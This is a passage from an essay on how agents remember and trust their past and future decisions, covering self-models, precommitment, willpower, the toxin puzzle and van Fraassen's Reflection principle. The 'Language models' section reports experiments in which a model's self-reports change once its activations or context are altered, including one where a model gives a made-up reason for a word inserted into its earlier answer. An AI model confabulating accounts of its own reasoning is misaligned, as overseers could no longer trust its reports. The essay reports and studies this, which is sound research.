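Lower confidence can then lead to bad decisions about checking. Repeating a month's check takes the historian 3 hours and missed errors lose her 10, so her rule was to repeat it only if her credence in the notes was below 0.7. Suppose her memory of having done a check properly is right nine times in ten, but after many repeats it feels so faint that she gives it a credence of only 0.6. She repeats the check, expecting to save 0.4 × 10 = 4 hours, but on average she saves only 0.1 × 10 = 1 hour and so loses two hours each time. She would do better to rely on a dated tick beside each bundle, which does not fade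 when the checks become routine.

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder who check excessively may have better grounds for doubt than these volunteers. According to the review *Remembering what you did* (Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar, 2026), studies have found relatively consistently that they remember their own movements less well and trust those memories less, although their general memory shows no clear deficit. One proposal is that they imagine actions as vividly as they perform them, so they cannot easily tell whether they locked the door or only imagined it. Mazor and colleagues mention a study in which people with the diagnosis tended to mistake real actions for imagined ones, while people with milder checking habits tended to make the opposite mistake. These biases would lead the first group to check too often and the second too little, even if their memories were equally poor.

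### Rebuilding the past from a model of oneself

Psychologists know little about how people remember their own decisions. Mazor and colleagues looked through the 617 studies in a recent meta-analysis of memory for events and found none that had asked participants what they themselves did or decided. One reason is that the answers are hard to interpret. Someone who correctly says that she turned right in a maze may remember doing it, may know that she is the sort of person who turns right, or may look at the maze again and prefer to turn right.

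Mazor and colleagues argue that people normally combine these sources. A person uses her self-model, a simplified picture of what she tends to do, to fill the gaps in a faint memory. Formally, her prior credence comes from the self-model, and she updates it on the memory trace by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the historian is looking for a letter. She puts letters in the correspondent's folder 80 per cent of the time and in a box for the year otherwise. She vaguely remembers using the box, and she is twice as likely to have such a memory if she used the box as if she used the folder. Her credence that the letter is in the folder becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or about 0.67, so she should still look there first. If the memory were clear, and twenty times as likely if she had used the box, that credence would fall to about 0.17 and she should start with the box.

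Remembering this way saves effort, because she need not store every act separately if her habits are regular. It can also reveal facts about the world. In an example from Mazor and colleagues, a cyclist remembers riding home through the city last Thursday. He knows he takes the river path unless it is flooded, so he infers that it was flooded that day. They suggest that people with Alzheimer's disease might recover some lost information in a similar way if they kept to a routine, but nobody has yet tested this prediction.

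The method fails when the person has changed. Suppose the historian filed mostly by year when she started, using the box 80 per cent of the time, and later switched to folders. If she is looking for a letter from that early period and relies on her present habit, her vague memory of the box again leaves her with a credence of 0.67 in the folder. Using her old habit, she would have reached 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 2), or about 0.11. She therefore looks in the wrong place while feeling that she has good reason to.

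Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of error within minutes of a decision in three experiments, reported in *I would not have done that*. In the first experiment, 300 people searched a six-by-six grid for hidden black squares and lost a point for every white square they touched. About two minutes after the first round, they saw where the black squares had been and tried to repeat their original guesses, including the mistakes, for a bonus of up to two dollars. They had touched 13.8 white squares on average in the original round, but only 8.6 when they tried to repeat it. Many knew they had touched fewer, but those who believed they had matched their original number were still about five squares below it.

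In between, half the participants had played grids with a hidden symmetry, which they learned to exploit. Sawa and colleagues had designed the experiment to test a different prediction, that these participants would remember guessing as if they had known about the symmetry from the beginning. They did not, since they repeated 8.3 mistakes and the others 8.9, a difference small enough to be chance. The mistakes that participants did not repeat are also ambiguous evidence, because playing well in this game means touching fewer squares, so anyone who forgot some of her guesses would seem to remember playing better than she had.

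In the next game, people made the same number of choices whether they played well or badly, which avoided that problem. In each of 60 rounds, 100 people chose one of three boxes, only one of which contained gems. They then went through the same rounds again and tried to repeat their choices. They repeated 66 per cent of them, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. They repeated 70 per cent of the choices that had won gems and 63 per cent of those that had not. In a third experiment, with another 100 people and 50 rounds, the figures were 69 and 62 per cent. *Setting limits on self-deception* discusses whether people forget bad news because they want to.

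One of the three positions never held gems. Participants gradually learned to avoid it, but when they repeated their choices in the second experiment, they avoided it about equally from start to finish, as though they had known all along. This result is fragile, because they chose the empty position 25 per cent of the time originally and 24 per cent when repeating, and the difference did not recur in the third experiment. In that experiment, Sawa and colleagues told participants the rule beforehand and marked the gem boxes in green. The researchers think seeing the answers helped people correct for the answers' influence.

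The mistakes people made are stronger evidence that they reconstruct their earlier decisions. When participants failed to repeat a winning choice, they had to pick one of the two other boxes, so by chance they would pick the never-winning position half the time. They picked it about 40 per cent of the time in the second experiment and 38 per cent in the third. Each box also had a number showing how many gems or stones it held. There was no penalty for stones, so the higher number was the sensible choice, and in both experiments about 65 per cent of misremembered choices went to the higher of the two remaining numbers. When people couldn't remember their choice, they seem to have picked what would have been reasonable. The results cannot show whether they relied on an idea of what they are like or just made the decision again.

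In the third experiment, participants' confidence gave some indication of their accuracy. Their confidence ratings averaged 61 when they repeated a choice correctly and 47 when they did not. But among correct answers, ratings averaged 64 for choices that had won gems and 59 for those that had not, so a memory can feel more certain partly because it is pleasant.

In some brain disorders, the self-model can almost entirely shape what a person seems to remember. Mazor and colleagues describe B.E., a shopkeeper who used to earn extra money by counting stock for other shops. After an operation on an aneurysm, he repeatedly remembered stocktakes that had never happened, often in shops where he had never worked. These false memories all resembled his old life. Mazor and colleagues explain this as reconstruction from a badly damaged memory trace that still feels familiar.

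A healthy person who reconstructs an old decision can make a similar, milder mistake. If the historian tries to recall why she left out the letters before 1890, she may settle on the reason that would persuade her today, such as the size of the book. That reason would fit everything she knows about herself, but it could still be wrong if she left them out because the catalogue claimed they were forgeries. Mazor and colleagues add that the error can sustain itself, because people learn what they are like partly from what they remember doing. If she believes she is always careful, she will tend to remember careful decisions, which then seem to confirm the belief. She is most likely to misremember acts that were out of character, and those are often the ones she most needs on record.

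### Language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the text so far. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, used this to test whether a model can report an earlier secret choice. He gave two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". His test program inserted the "DONE" itself. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers spread across all ten.

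Shkolnikov concludes that no choice existed before the question. Every run had the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time and could not already have chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. The models did keep to a choice when the text contained one. When the instructions named option 8 as the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9 per cent of the probability. When he let a model pick an option at random and left that pick in the text, later answers matched it about 99 per cent of the time. These models had nowhere to write down a choice before replying, so the result may not apply to a model that can reason in private notes first.

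How well a model knows what it did earlier therefore depends a lot on what remains in the text. Wu tested fifteen language models as judges and swapped their preferences, as Johansson had swapped faces. The models missed almost no swaps when their earlier reasoning was still in the text, but missed over half once he removed it. He argues that they had been comparing pieces of text and had no separate knowledge of their own judgements. A person who finds an altered decision by rereading her notes does much the same, and she too would miss the change without them.

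In 2025, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic reported signs of a different kind of check in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He inserted an unrelated word into a Claude model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the internal activity pattern for that word to the model's processing of the earlier text, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity as well as on the visible words. That activity works as a record of what the model was about to say, and Lindsey was able to falsify it.

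## When to keep a past self's decision

Even an agent with a perfect record of an old decision has to decide whether to act on it. The historian may be certain that she decided to leave out the early letters and still wonder whether to stick to that decision.

### Information and judgement

She can rely on her past self for information without deferring to her past self's judgement. If she finds a note that reads "left out, catalogue lists them as forgeries", she can believe that the catalogue listed the letters that way and still think that leaving them out was wrong, because a chapter on forged letters would suit her book. She can also defer to her past self's judgement without having the information behind it. If she has lost the reason for a decision, she can still keep the decision because her decisions in the archive have usually turned out well.

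Whether she should defer depends on how her judgement now compares with her judgement then. Suppose seven in ten of her early decisions have held up, and a wrong decision about the letters would mean 50 hours of rewriting. On a good day she would answer the question correctly nine times in ten. A fresh decision would then save her 0.2 × 50 = 10 hours on average, so she should reopen the old one if the review takes less than 10 hours. In the last winter, when she is tired and looking for a reason to stop, she might answer correctly only six times in ten. A fresh decision would then lose her 5 hours on average, even if it took no time to make. If she knew how poor her winter judgement was, she could review the question and still keep her old decision, but she may not notice at the time.

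This comparison assumes that both selves want the same thing. Present bias creates a disagreement that better information cannot settle.

### Binding a later self or planning around it

Strotz proposed two remedies for this kind of conflict. The agent can bind its later self, which he called precommitment, or it can choose the best of the plans its later self will carry out, which he called consistent planning.

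Suppose the historian has to order material from the archive a month ahead, and her β is 0.6. A large box would take the whole afternoon and lead to a section worth 9 a month later. A small box would take half the afternoon, leave her free time worth 3, and lead to a shorter section worth 5.5 a month later. An afternoon off is worth 6. When she places the order, the large box is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 to her, the small box 0.6 × (3 + 5.5) = 5.1, and the afternoon off 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. On the day, the large box is still worth 5.4, but the afternoon off is now worth 6, so she would leave the box unopened. The small box is now worth 3 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 6.3, so she would work through it. A consistent planner therefore orders the small box, which is worth 5.1 to her when she orders. A planner who overestimates her resolve orders the large box but ends up taking the afternoon off, which was worth only 3.6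 when she ordered.

She could also order the large box and promise to pay a fee worth 1 if she doesn't use it. The afternoon off would then be worth only 5 on the day, so she would work. This plan is worth 5.4 when she places the order, so she should be willing to give up to 0.3 to set it up.

Strotz thought people often bind themselves in this way. He pointed to savings clubs with poor rates of return, and to his own choice to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He was puzzled that people did not bind themselves more. He thought they hold back because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open.

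A moderate penalty can deter the historian from an expected temptation while leaving her free to respond to unexpected events. Suppose there is one chance in ten that a visiting expert will be free that afternoon, and a meeting would be worth 15. If she has bound herself irrevocably to the large box, she cannot go, and her plan is worth 5.4. If she has ordered the small box, she can go, and the plan is worth 0.9 × 5.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 15 = 5.49, so she does better without the binding. The fee of 1 is better than either. It is large enough to keep her at her desk on an ordinary afternoon but small enough that she would pay it to meet the expert, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 5.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 14 = 5.70.

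Strotz added that people who bind themselves should expect to regret it, at least for a moment, because otherwise they would not have needed to bind themselves. So wanting to escape a commitment when the time comes is poor evidence that making it was a mistake.

### Willpower as self-prediction

People also resist temptation when they face no penalty and have not reduced their plans. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains this as a bargain between a person's selves. In *"Eyes open" self-control*, he argues that someone can treat her successive choices as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, although all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Because she uses today's choice to predict her later ones, more than today's reward depends on it. Scott-Kakures (2002), reviewing Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, describes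 the will on this account as bargaining among interests that compete but partly cooperate.

The historian is choosing between a free afternoon worth 6 now and a finished section worth 9 later. Her bias towards the present reduces the section's value to 5.4 today, so if she considers this choice alone, she prefers the free afternoon. But suppose she will face the same choice on four later afternoons, and expects to do on all of them whatever she does today. If she works every time, the five sections are worth 5 × 5.4 = 27 to her today. If she takes every afternoon off, she gets 6 today and four later afternoons worth 3.6 each, or 20.4 in total. She now prefers to work, even though she is as biased towards the present as before.

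Her difficulty is that she can imagine a better outcome, in which she takes today off and works the other four afternoons. The table shows how she values each combination today.

| | She holds out on the four later afternoons | She gives in on the four later afternoons |
|---|---|---|
| She holds out today | 27 | 19.8 |
| She gives in today | 27.6 | 20.4 |

In both columns she gains 0.6 by giving in today. *On Defecting On Yourself* retells Ainslie's example of a sober alcoholic in this position. He would most like to have one last binge and stop tomorrow. But once he drinks, he has less reason to believe he will stop tomorrow, since his future self will be much like him. He has even less reason if he drinks on a natural date for quitting, such as New Year's Day, because if he fails then, he can hardly expect to succeed on an ordinary day.

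The historian doesn't need to be sure that today's choice will settle the four later ones. Let p be her credence that it will. If it does, holding out today gives her four sections worth 5.4 each instead of four afternoons worth 3.6 each, a gain of 7.2. If it doesn't, she will do the same on those afternoons whatever she does now. Holding out means giving up 0.6 today, so she should do it if p × 7.2 is more than 0.6, which means p above about 8.3 per cent.

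The threshold for p depends on β and on the number of later afternoons. With only one later afternoon, she would need p above a third. If β were 0.5, she would give up 1.5 today for a possible gain of 6, and would need p above 0.25. If β were below about 0.29, she would take today off even if she were certain that her choice settled all the others. Ainslie thinks people discount along a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, so distant rewards keep a relatively large share of their value. If so, a long series of later choices can add a lot to what depends on the present one.

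A known end to the series weakens the bargain. On the last afternoon, the historian has no later choices to protect, so the free time is worth more to her, 6 against 5.4. If she foresees this on the fourth afternoon, she knows that holding out won't affect the fifth, so she has no reason to hold out then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier afternoon, back to today. The bargain is more secure if the series has no definite end, for example if she thinks of the five afternoons as part of how she will work on every later book.

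One might also doubt that people make such calculations. The forum post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* argues that people rarely reason about their future selves as they would about other players in a game, perhaps because it takes too much thought. In the post's example, a recovering alcoholic stays sober because sobriety has become part of who she is. Ainslie (2021) allows for something like this in *Willpower with and without effort*, where he holds that a person who reliably sees her choices as test cases may come to prefer the long-term reward without a struggle and experience the result as a habit.

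### Cause or only evidence

A more serious objection to Ainslie's account is that today's choice may predict the historian's later choices without affecting them. Suppose her notebook shows that in weeks when she worked on Monday, she worked on 80 per cent of the other afternoons, and in weeks when she took Monday off, only 40 per cent. How well she had slept could explain both her choice on Monday and her choices later in the week. If so, forcing herself to work on a Monday after sleeping badly would not make her more likely to work on Tuesday.

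Decision theorists disagree about what she should do in that case. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes the disagreement for an agent who is fairly sure that copies of her will decide as she does. Under causal decision theory, she should ignore their decisions because she does not cause them, while under evidential decision theory she should take them into account. An evidential reasoner would therefore count the full 40-point difference between the historian's good and bad weeks as a reason to work on Monday, while a causal reasoner would count only the part that Monday's work causes.

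Even a small causal part can be enough. With four later afternoons, the historian needs her work today to raise her chance of working on each of them by a little over 8 percentage points, about a fifth of the gap in her notebook. It could plausibly do so through what she remembers. To work on the second afternoon, with three left after it, she needs a credence above 0.6/5.4, or about 11 per cent, that her choice will settle the rest. Suppose her credence would be 30 per cent if she remembered working the day before, and 5 per cent if she remembered giving in. She then works on the second afternoon only if she worked on the first, so the first choice causes the second.

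Beliefs of this kind, about how one's own decision relates to the decisions of others, are true if the agents believe them. Armstrong calls them "self-confirming linkings". The historian cannot create one just by wishing for it, since her later selves have to remember what she did and draw the same conclusion. If she tends to shrug off her lapses, whether she works or takes time off on a single afternoon will make little difference.

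She could test this by tossing a coin each Monday to decide whether to work, and comparing the weeks that followed. Sleep could not explain a difference between them. But the test would miss much of the effect that interests Ainslie, because she would not think less of her willpower after taking an afternoon off because of a coin toss.

An earlier self cannot cause a later self to keep a decision that the later self has forgotten. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday without telling her the day. If a fair coin has landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit herself to a future decision as long as her future self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. Beauty can therefore commit both of her later selves on Sunday, because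 both will remember it, but she cannot commit her Tuesday self on Monday, because her Tuesday self will not remember Monday.

Beauty's Monday self can still expect her Tuesday self to reason the same way. This gives her evidence about what she will do on Tuesday, but no control over it. The historian's problem is easier to solve. She can write down a decision she is likely to forget, and the note can commit her later self if that self reads and trusts it.

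### Personal rules and a reputation with oneself

Ainslie's account depends on what people conclude from their own behaviour, which Bénabou and Tirole (2004) modelled economically in *Willpower and Personal Rules*. A personal rule is a commitment that a person keeps without outside enforcement. Their working paper gives diets, exercise regimens and religious precepts as examples. In the model, people are unsure how strong their willpower is and judge it by their past actions, because they have forgotten their motives. A lapse can therefore become a precedent that weakens later self-restraint.

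Suppose the historian thinks she is equally likely to be strong-willed or weak-willed. A strong-willed person would miss one planned morning in ten, counting all reasons, and a weak-willed person would miss six in ten. After a missed morning, her credence that she is strong-willed falls from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.14. It falls only because she has forgotten that she had a fever, which would have kept either kind of person in bed. If she remembered the fever, her credence would stay at 0.5.

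She could protect herself by writing "fever" in the notebook when she is ill, but she might also write it as an excuse when she is well. Suppose real fevers keep both strong-willed and weak-willed people away on 5 per cent of mornings, and weak-willed people invent a fever on another 10 per cent. When she later finds an entry for a fever, her credence that she is strong-willed should fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25. This is better than 0.14, but even an honest entry lowers her credence, because she cannot tell it from a false one. Bénabou and Tirole likewise find that people's ability to distort their memories of their conduct, or the reasons they give for it, limits their self-regulation.

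According to *Willpower and personal rules*, people can achieve more self-control when they have more confidence in themselves, and less when they have previously been under external constraints. The historian's figures suggest why constraints might have this effect. If she works on a morning when nobody is checking, her credence that she is strong-willed rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.69. If she works because her publisher has threatened to cancel the contract, and she would have worked under that threat whatever her willpower, she learns nothing about her willpower. After a year of strict deadlines, she could have a finished draft but no more reason than before to trust herself to work without them.

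Bénabou and Tirole also find that people may adopt rules that are too rigid, citing miserliness, workaholism and anorexia as results. Someone who expects to forget her reasons has a motive to refuse even sensible exceptions. The historian might work through a fever because in the spring she will remember only whether she worked. Keeping the rule would then harm her, which her earlier self never wanted when she made it to get a book finished.

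### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Ainslie's bargain gives the historian a reason to form an intention because she will benefit from acting on it. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, the benefit comes only from having the intention. As Hinchman (2010) presents the puzzle in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, an eccentric billionaire offers a person a million dollars if at midnight she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make her quite ill for a day or two but do no lasting harm. The billionaire has a reliable device for detecting intentions, and he will pay in the morning, before she has to drink. He doesn't care whether she drinks. His terms exclude tricks such as a side bet or a machine that would force the toxin on her.

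Forming the intention seems to be impossible, even though it looks like an easy way to earn the money. At noon the million will already be in her account or not, and drinking can only make her ill. She can see this at midnight, so she expects to have no reason to drink at noon and cannot sincerely plan to do it. She could easily have formed the intention if the billionaire had offered to pay her for drinking. Kavka designed the puzzle as an objection to the philosopher David Gauthier, who answered it in several papers, but Hinchman describes Kavka's verdict as the received view.

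She could have a reason to drink if the billionaire came back every year. Suppose that next year she could convince herself that she would drink only if she remembered having drunk this year. Drinking this year would then help her earn the next million, so she would have a reason to do it at noon. She would again intend the act because of what it achieves, as the historian does when she works today for the sake of later afternoons.

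### Regret as a test for reconsidering

Resisting a temptation can look like drinking the toxin, since in both cases the person carries out a plan that she would drop if she reconsidered it at the time. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, separates the two cases by what she expects to feel afterwards. His no-regret condition requires a person who forms an intention to expect that she will not regret following through and will regret failing to. The historian who plans to work on Friday meets this condition, because she expects to be glad on Saturday if she does and sorry if she doesn't. The person in Kavka's puzzle expects to regret drinking the toxin and to be glad if she leaves it alone, so she does not meet it.

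Under Bratman's test, only settled regret counts, meaning regret felt after the moment of action, once the temptation has gone. The test is therefore consistent with Strotz's remark that people who bind themselves should expect to regret it for a moment.

Hinchman accepts that later regret matters but thinks Bratman has picked the wrong kind. In his counterexample, the person offered the million also has an important lecture to give in the afternoon, and has just thought of a serious objection to her argument. Reconsidering in the morning whether to drink the toxin would distract her, which would be worse for her than the illness. She will not regret drinking without thinking about it, because she will have saved the lecture, but if she reconsiders and refuses, she will regret having reconsidered. She meets both parts of Bratman's condition, but Hinchman thinks she cannot form the intention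 to drink, because she has a good reason not to reopen the question but no reason to drink.

His alternative uses what he calls trust regret, which is regret at having relied on the self who formed the intention. A person who follows through without deliberating again is trusting that earlier self, so she can form an intention only if she can foresee a future in which she does not regret that trust. Someone who resists a temptation may distrust her plan while the temptation lasts, but afterwards she is glad she relied on it. The lecturer would see in hindsight that her midnight self had given her no reason to make herself ill.

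The counterexample depends on the judgement that the lecturer cannot form the intention to drink. Hinchman himself took the opposite view in an earlier paper. A defender of Bratman could say that the lecturer can intend to drink, just as people carry out pointless items on a schedule because rearranging it would be more trouble. But Hinchman's distinction is useful even if the defender is right, because a person can be glad that she did not reopen a decision and still think it was a bad one.

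Another of Hinchman's cases, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, raises a different problem for Bratman. A person is about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents. She still loves them, and plans to spend a week with them first to show it. She expects to regret the visit soon afterwards and to go on regretting it. On Bratman's condition she should be unable to form this intention, but she obviously can. Hinchman concludes that the relevant point of view is the one she projects from how she now understands her life, which may differ from the one she expects to have. He makes the same point about someone who has always expected to end up depressed and to see all her efforts as pointless, but who can still make plans.

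This lets a person keep some sensible plans, but it also gives her an excuse to dismiss any regret she doesn't like. Hinchman admits that it is sometimes irrational to ignore a coming change of outlook, such as one that may follow parenthood. He offers no simple rule for telling which changes should count. The historian can reasonably set aside her future regret if she expects to lose interest in scholarship and regret the whole book. But if she expects to regret it because her children hardly saw her for two years, she should probably take that regret seriously now.

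In a 1999 article that Hinchman cites, Richard Holton argues that weak-willed people revise their intentions too readily, and he distinguishes this from acting against one's better judgement. On his view, a resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to withstand inclinations she expects to have later. If the historian resolved to write the hardest chapter first because she knew she would dread it, her dread is no reason to reconsider, but learning that another historian has just published the same chapter would be.

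Hinchman's account of trust explains how she can do this without checking every decision she has made. A person who trusts someone does not keep weighing the evidence that he is reliable, but she would stop relying on him if she noticed signs that he was not. The historian can likewise rely on her old decisions without rechecking them, but she should reopen one if she sees that she made it at two in the morning after a quarrel with her editor.

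Her decision about the early letters is a hard case for all of these rules because she has both a good reason and a suspect reason to reopen it. The letters look interesting, which may be new information, but adding them would also put off the chapter she finds hardest. She can separate the two reasons by writing the chapter first and then reconsidering the letters. If she still wants to add them when doing so would no longer delay the chapter, her interest is probably genuine.

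A commenter on *On Defecting On Yourself* rejects bargaining between selves. He thinks of himself as one entity extended through time, and goes to the gym because he planned to yesterday, unless he has new information. This is a strict version of Holton's advice, and it works for someone who can already follow it. The author replied that he wanted to go to the gym regularly but was still tempted to put off starting until next week, and asked whether the commenter never had such conflicts.

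### How selves with a shared goal can stay in a bad pattern

So far the selves have disagreed because of present bias, but distrust can do damage without it. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes two people who think of themselves as hard-working and stay up too late. Charlie would work better after an early night, but she slept late and did little today, so she would feel guilty about going to bed. Dean stays up because he doesn't believe he will work hard tomorrow even if he rests. The post gives a formal model of Dean's problem.

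At each step t, one temporal self chooses an option aₜ from a finite set, and u(aₜ) is the value of that option. All the selves share the same reward,

R = u(a₀) + γu(a₁) + γ²u(a₂) + …

where γ is a constant discount factor between 0 and 1, so their preferences never reverse. Each self is a function from the history of earlier choices to a choice now, and the agent is the whole series of these functions. Each self also has beliefs, which are probabilities for the functions that its successors might turn out to be. The agent is locally rational if no self could expect a higher reward by choosing differently, given its beliefs and the history so far. This is a version of equilibrium for a single person's selves.

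A simple agent of this kind has three options, worth 0, 1 and 2, and a discount factor of 0.9. Each self chooses 1 if every earlier self chose 1. If any self has done otherwise, every later self chooses 0. Each self knows that the others follow this pattern. A self that chooses 1 can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10, while a self that chooses 2 would get 2 and then nothing. No self has a reason to change, so the agent keeps choosing 1 for a total of 10, although it would get 20 if every self chose 2.

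The agent stays in this pattern because no self can change what the others would do in response, and each is right about them. A self that was less sure might take the risk. If it thought there was a chance p that its successors would follow its example and choose 2 from then on, trying would be worth 20p + 2(1 − p), which is more than 10 only if p is above about 0.44. Since no self tries, none finds out whether the punishment would follow. Dean is in a similar position if he never goes to bed early, because he never sees how he would work the next day.

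The threat is weak because the next self may not want to carry it out. If one self chooses 2 anyway, the next self is supposed to choose 0. But if the next self expects only zeros afterwards whatever it does, it would do better to choose 2. Game theorists call such a threat not credible, and they often require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is still its best choice after any history, including histories that would not occur if every player followed its strategy.

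That requirement rules out the bad pattern. Let m be the lowest total that the selves would ever collect from some point onwards, whatever had happened before. A self at that point could choose 2 and leave its successors to collect at least m, which is worth 0.9m to it. If it has nothing to gain by doing so, m must be at least 2 + 0.9m, and therefore at least 20. So selves who share a goal, remember every earlier choice and never carry out pointless threats will always choose 2. The proof depends on memory. Neither of the historian's selves could remember which filing system the other had used, so both were stuck using dates even without a threat.

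The forum post argues that subgame perfection is too strict a standard for dismissing the pattern, because real people do carry out punishments that no longer help them, and vengefulness can be useful for that very reason. On this view, the threat is credible if complete distrust of her future selves is the agent's identity. The post conjectures that a better identity could also replace calculation between selves, an idea that *Committing to a story about oneself* takes up.

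Dean may be less stuck, since he has never threatened himself and only expects to waste the next day. One early night would test that expectation, and if he is right, he loses only one evening's work. He should write down how the next day goes, or he may later remember only that he went to bed early and got less done that night.

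## How far to trust a future self

Dean distrusts his future self because he expects to waste the day. But a later self may know more than the present one, and that can be a good reason to leave a decision to it. Suppose the historian has sent one of the early letters to a laboratory for an ink test. Using the letter in her book would be worth 10 if it is genuine and −10 if it is forged. Her credence that it is genuine is 0.6, so using it on today's evidence is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. She thinks next month's report is equally likely to move her credence to 0.9 or to 0.3. At 0.9 she would use the letter, for an expected value of 8, and at 0.3 she would leave it out, for 0. Waiting for the report is therefore worth 4 on average, compared with 2 for deciding now.

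The calculation assumes that her later credence will be worth acting on. If she expects to be so attached to the letter by then that she will use it regardless of the report, waiting is worth only 2, and she gains nothing from the test.

### The Reflection principle

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle for this kind of trust, called Reflection. If P₀ is a person's credence now and P₁ her credence at some later time, then

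P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x

If the historian learned only that her credence in A would be x next month, she should adopt x today. If she doesn't know what it will be, her present credence should be the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Her credence meets this condition, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Van Fraassen originally argued that anyone who violates Reflection will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose the historian still sees a 0.5 chance that her credence will be 0.9 next month, but thinks that even then the letter would have only a 0.7 chance of being genuine. A bookmaker can offer her three bets, each of which she will consider fair when she makes it:

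- Today he pays her $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if the letter is genuine. They cancel the sale if her credence next month is not 0.9.
- Also today, he agrees to pay her $10 if her credence next month is 0.9, and she agrees to pay him $10 if it is not.
- Next month, if her credence is 0.9, he sells her the same kind of ticket for $90.

She loses $10 whether or not her credence reaches 0.9. If it does, she has sold a ticket for $70 and bought one back for $90, and the $10 from the other bet reduces her $20 loss to $10. If it doesn't, they cancel the sale and she pays him $10.

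### Expecting to forget or to be drugged

Critics soon found cases in which following Reflection would be absurd. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts them into six types. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain she will take it tomorrow knows that her credence will then be 0.99, so by Reflection she should be 99 per cent confident today that she can fly. But taking the drug is no evidence that she can. A bookmaker could still profit by buying from her today, for a few cents, a ticket that pays $100 if she flies, and selling it back to her tomorrow for $99. Her best protection is to give her purse to a friend, since believing today that she can fly would only give her the false belief sooner.

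William Talbott's counterexample relies only on ordinary forgetting. A woman is eating spaghetti and expects to forget what she ate. She will remember only that she has spaghetti for dinner one night in ten, so her later credence that she had it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection implies that she should lower her credence to 0.1 now, while the plate is in front of her. On the mountain path, the traveller to Shangri-La similarly expects to become unsure of what she can now see.

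Most early critics used cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. Van Fraassen (1995) answered them with a more general treatment that no longer relied on Dutch books. Christensen concluded instead that a person's beliefs at different times need not fit together any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because a person who makes inferences and plans needs her earlier and later selves to agree more than two strangers do.

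### When Reflection holds

Briggs's solution, Qualified Reflection, keeps the principle for people who are certain of two things about every piece of evidence B that they might receive. They must be certain that their later self will judge how B bears on A as they judge it now, and that whatever their later self takes as evidence will be true:

P₀(P₁(A | B) = P₀(A | B)) = 1

P₀(B | P₁(B) = 1) = 1

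The ink test illustrates why these conditions are enough. Suppose only a clean report would justify a credence of 0.9 by the historian's present standards. If she is certain that she will read the report correctly, she can reach 0.9 only by receiving a clean one. So if she learned that she will reach 0.9, she could infer that a clean report is coming, and she should move to 0.9 at once. Briggs proves the general case from the axioms of probability, assuming that the person knows her own present credences, that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence will turn up, and that she can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

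The woman eating spaghetti fails the first condition because her later credence will leave out evidence she has now. LSQ fails the first condition if it raises confidence without any evidence, and the second if it makes people believe in false evidence, such as a voice from the clouds telling them they can fly.

Luc Bovens gives a harder example. A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position justifiably come to doubt theirs within three months. The case seems to show that she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs disagrees, provided that the scientist expects the evidence to be true and not misleading. Suppose scientists end up with a credence of 0.01 in eight out of ten such discoveries and 0.95 in the others. Her credence today should then be about 0.2, since she already has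 good evidence of what she is likely to find.

Hardly anyone can be certain that she will never misjudge her evidence. Briggs therefore adds a formula for partial trust, Distorted Reflection:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x − D

Here D is the amount by which she expects x to exceed the credence that her evidence will justify, and it can vary with x. In Patrick Maher's example, a magician named Persi is so persuasive that anyone who hears him report a coin toss becomes certain that he is right. His friend is 90 per cent sure that Persi knows the result, and thinks he is otherwise guessing. If Persi reports heads, the evidence will justify a credence of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 in heads, but his friend will be certain, so D is 0.05. In the spaghetti case D is about −0.9, because the later self will be much too unsure.

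D can also be close to zero for someone who expects to make mistakes. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe "Rational Joe", who thinks he is as likely to overestimate the weight of his evidence as to underestimate it. His expected errors cancel out, so he can take his later credences at face value. The historian cannot do this for her last winter, because she expects to lean towards whatever would let her stop.

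Changes in a person's standards are harder to classify. Briggs imagines an agnostic who expects to be 90 per cent confident that God exists if she enrols at a university whose professors all think people may choose their beliefs. If she thinks the university would ruin her judgement, she should ignore this prediction. If she thinks it would teach her to notice evidence that she now misses, she should become 90 per cent confident now. If she is unsure which it would do, her confidence should be somewhere in between. The formula can't determine how good the university is, so she has to judge that by her present standards.

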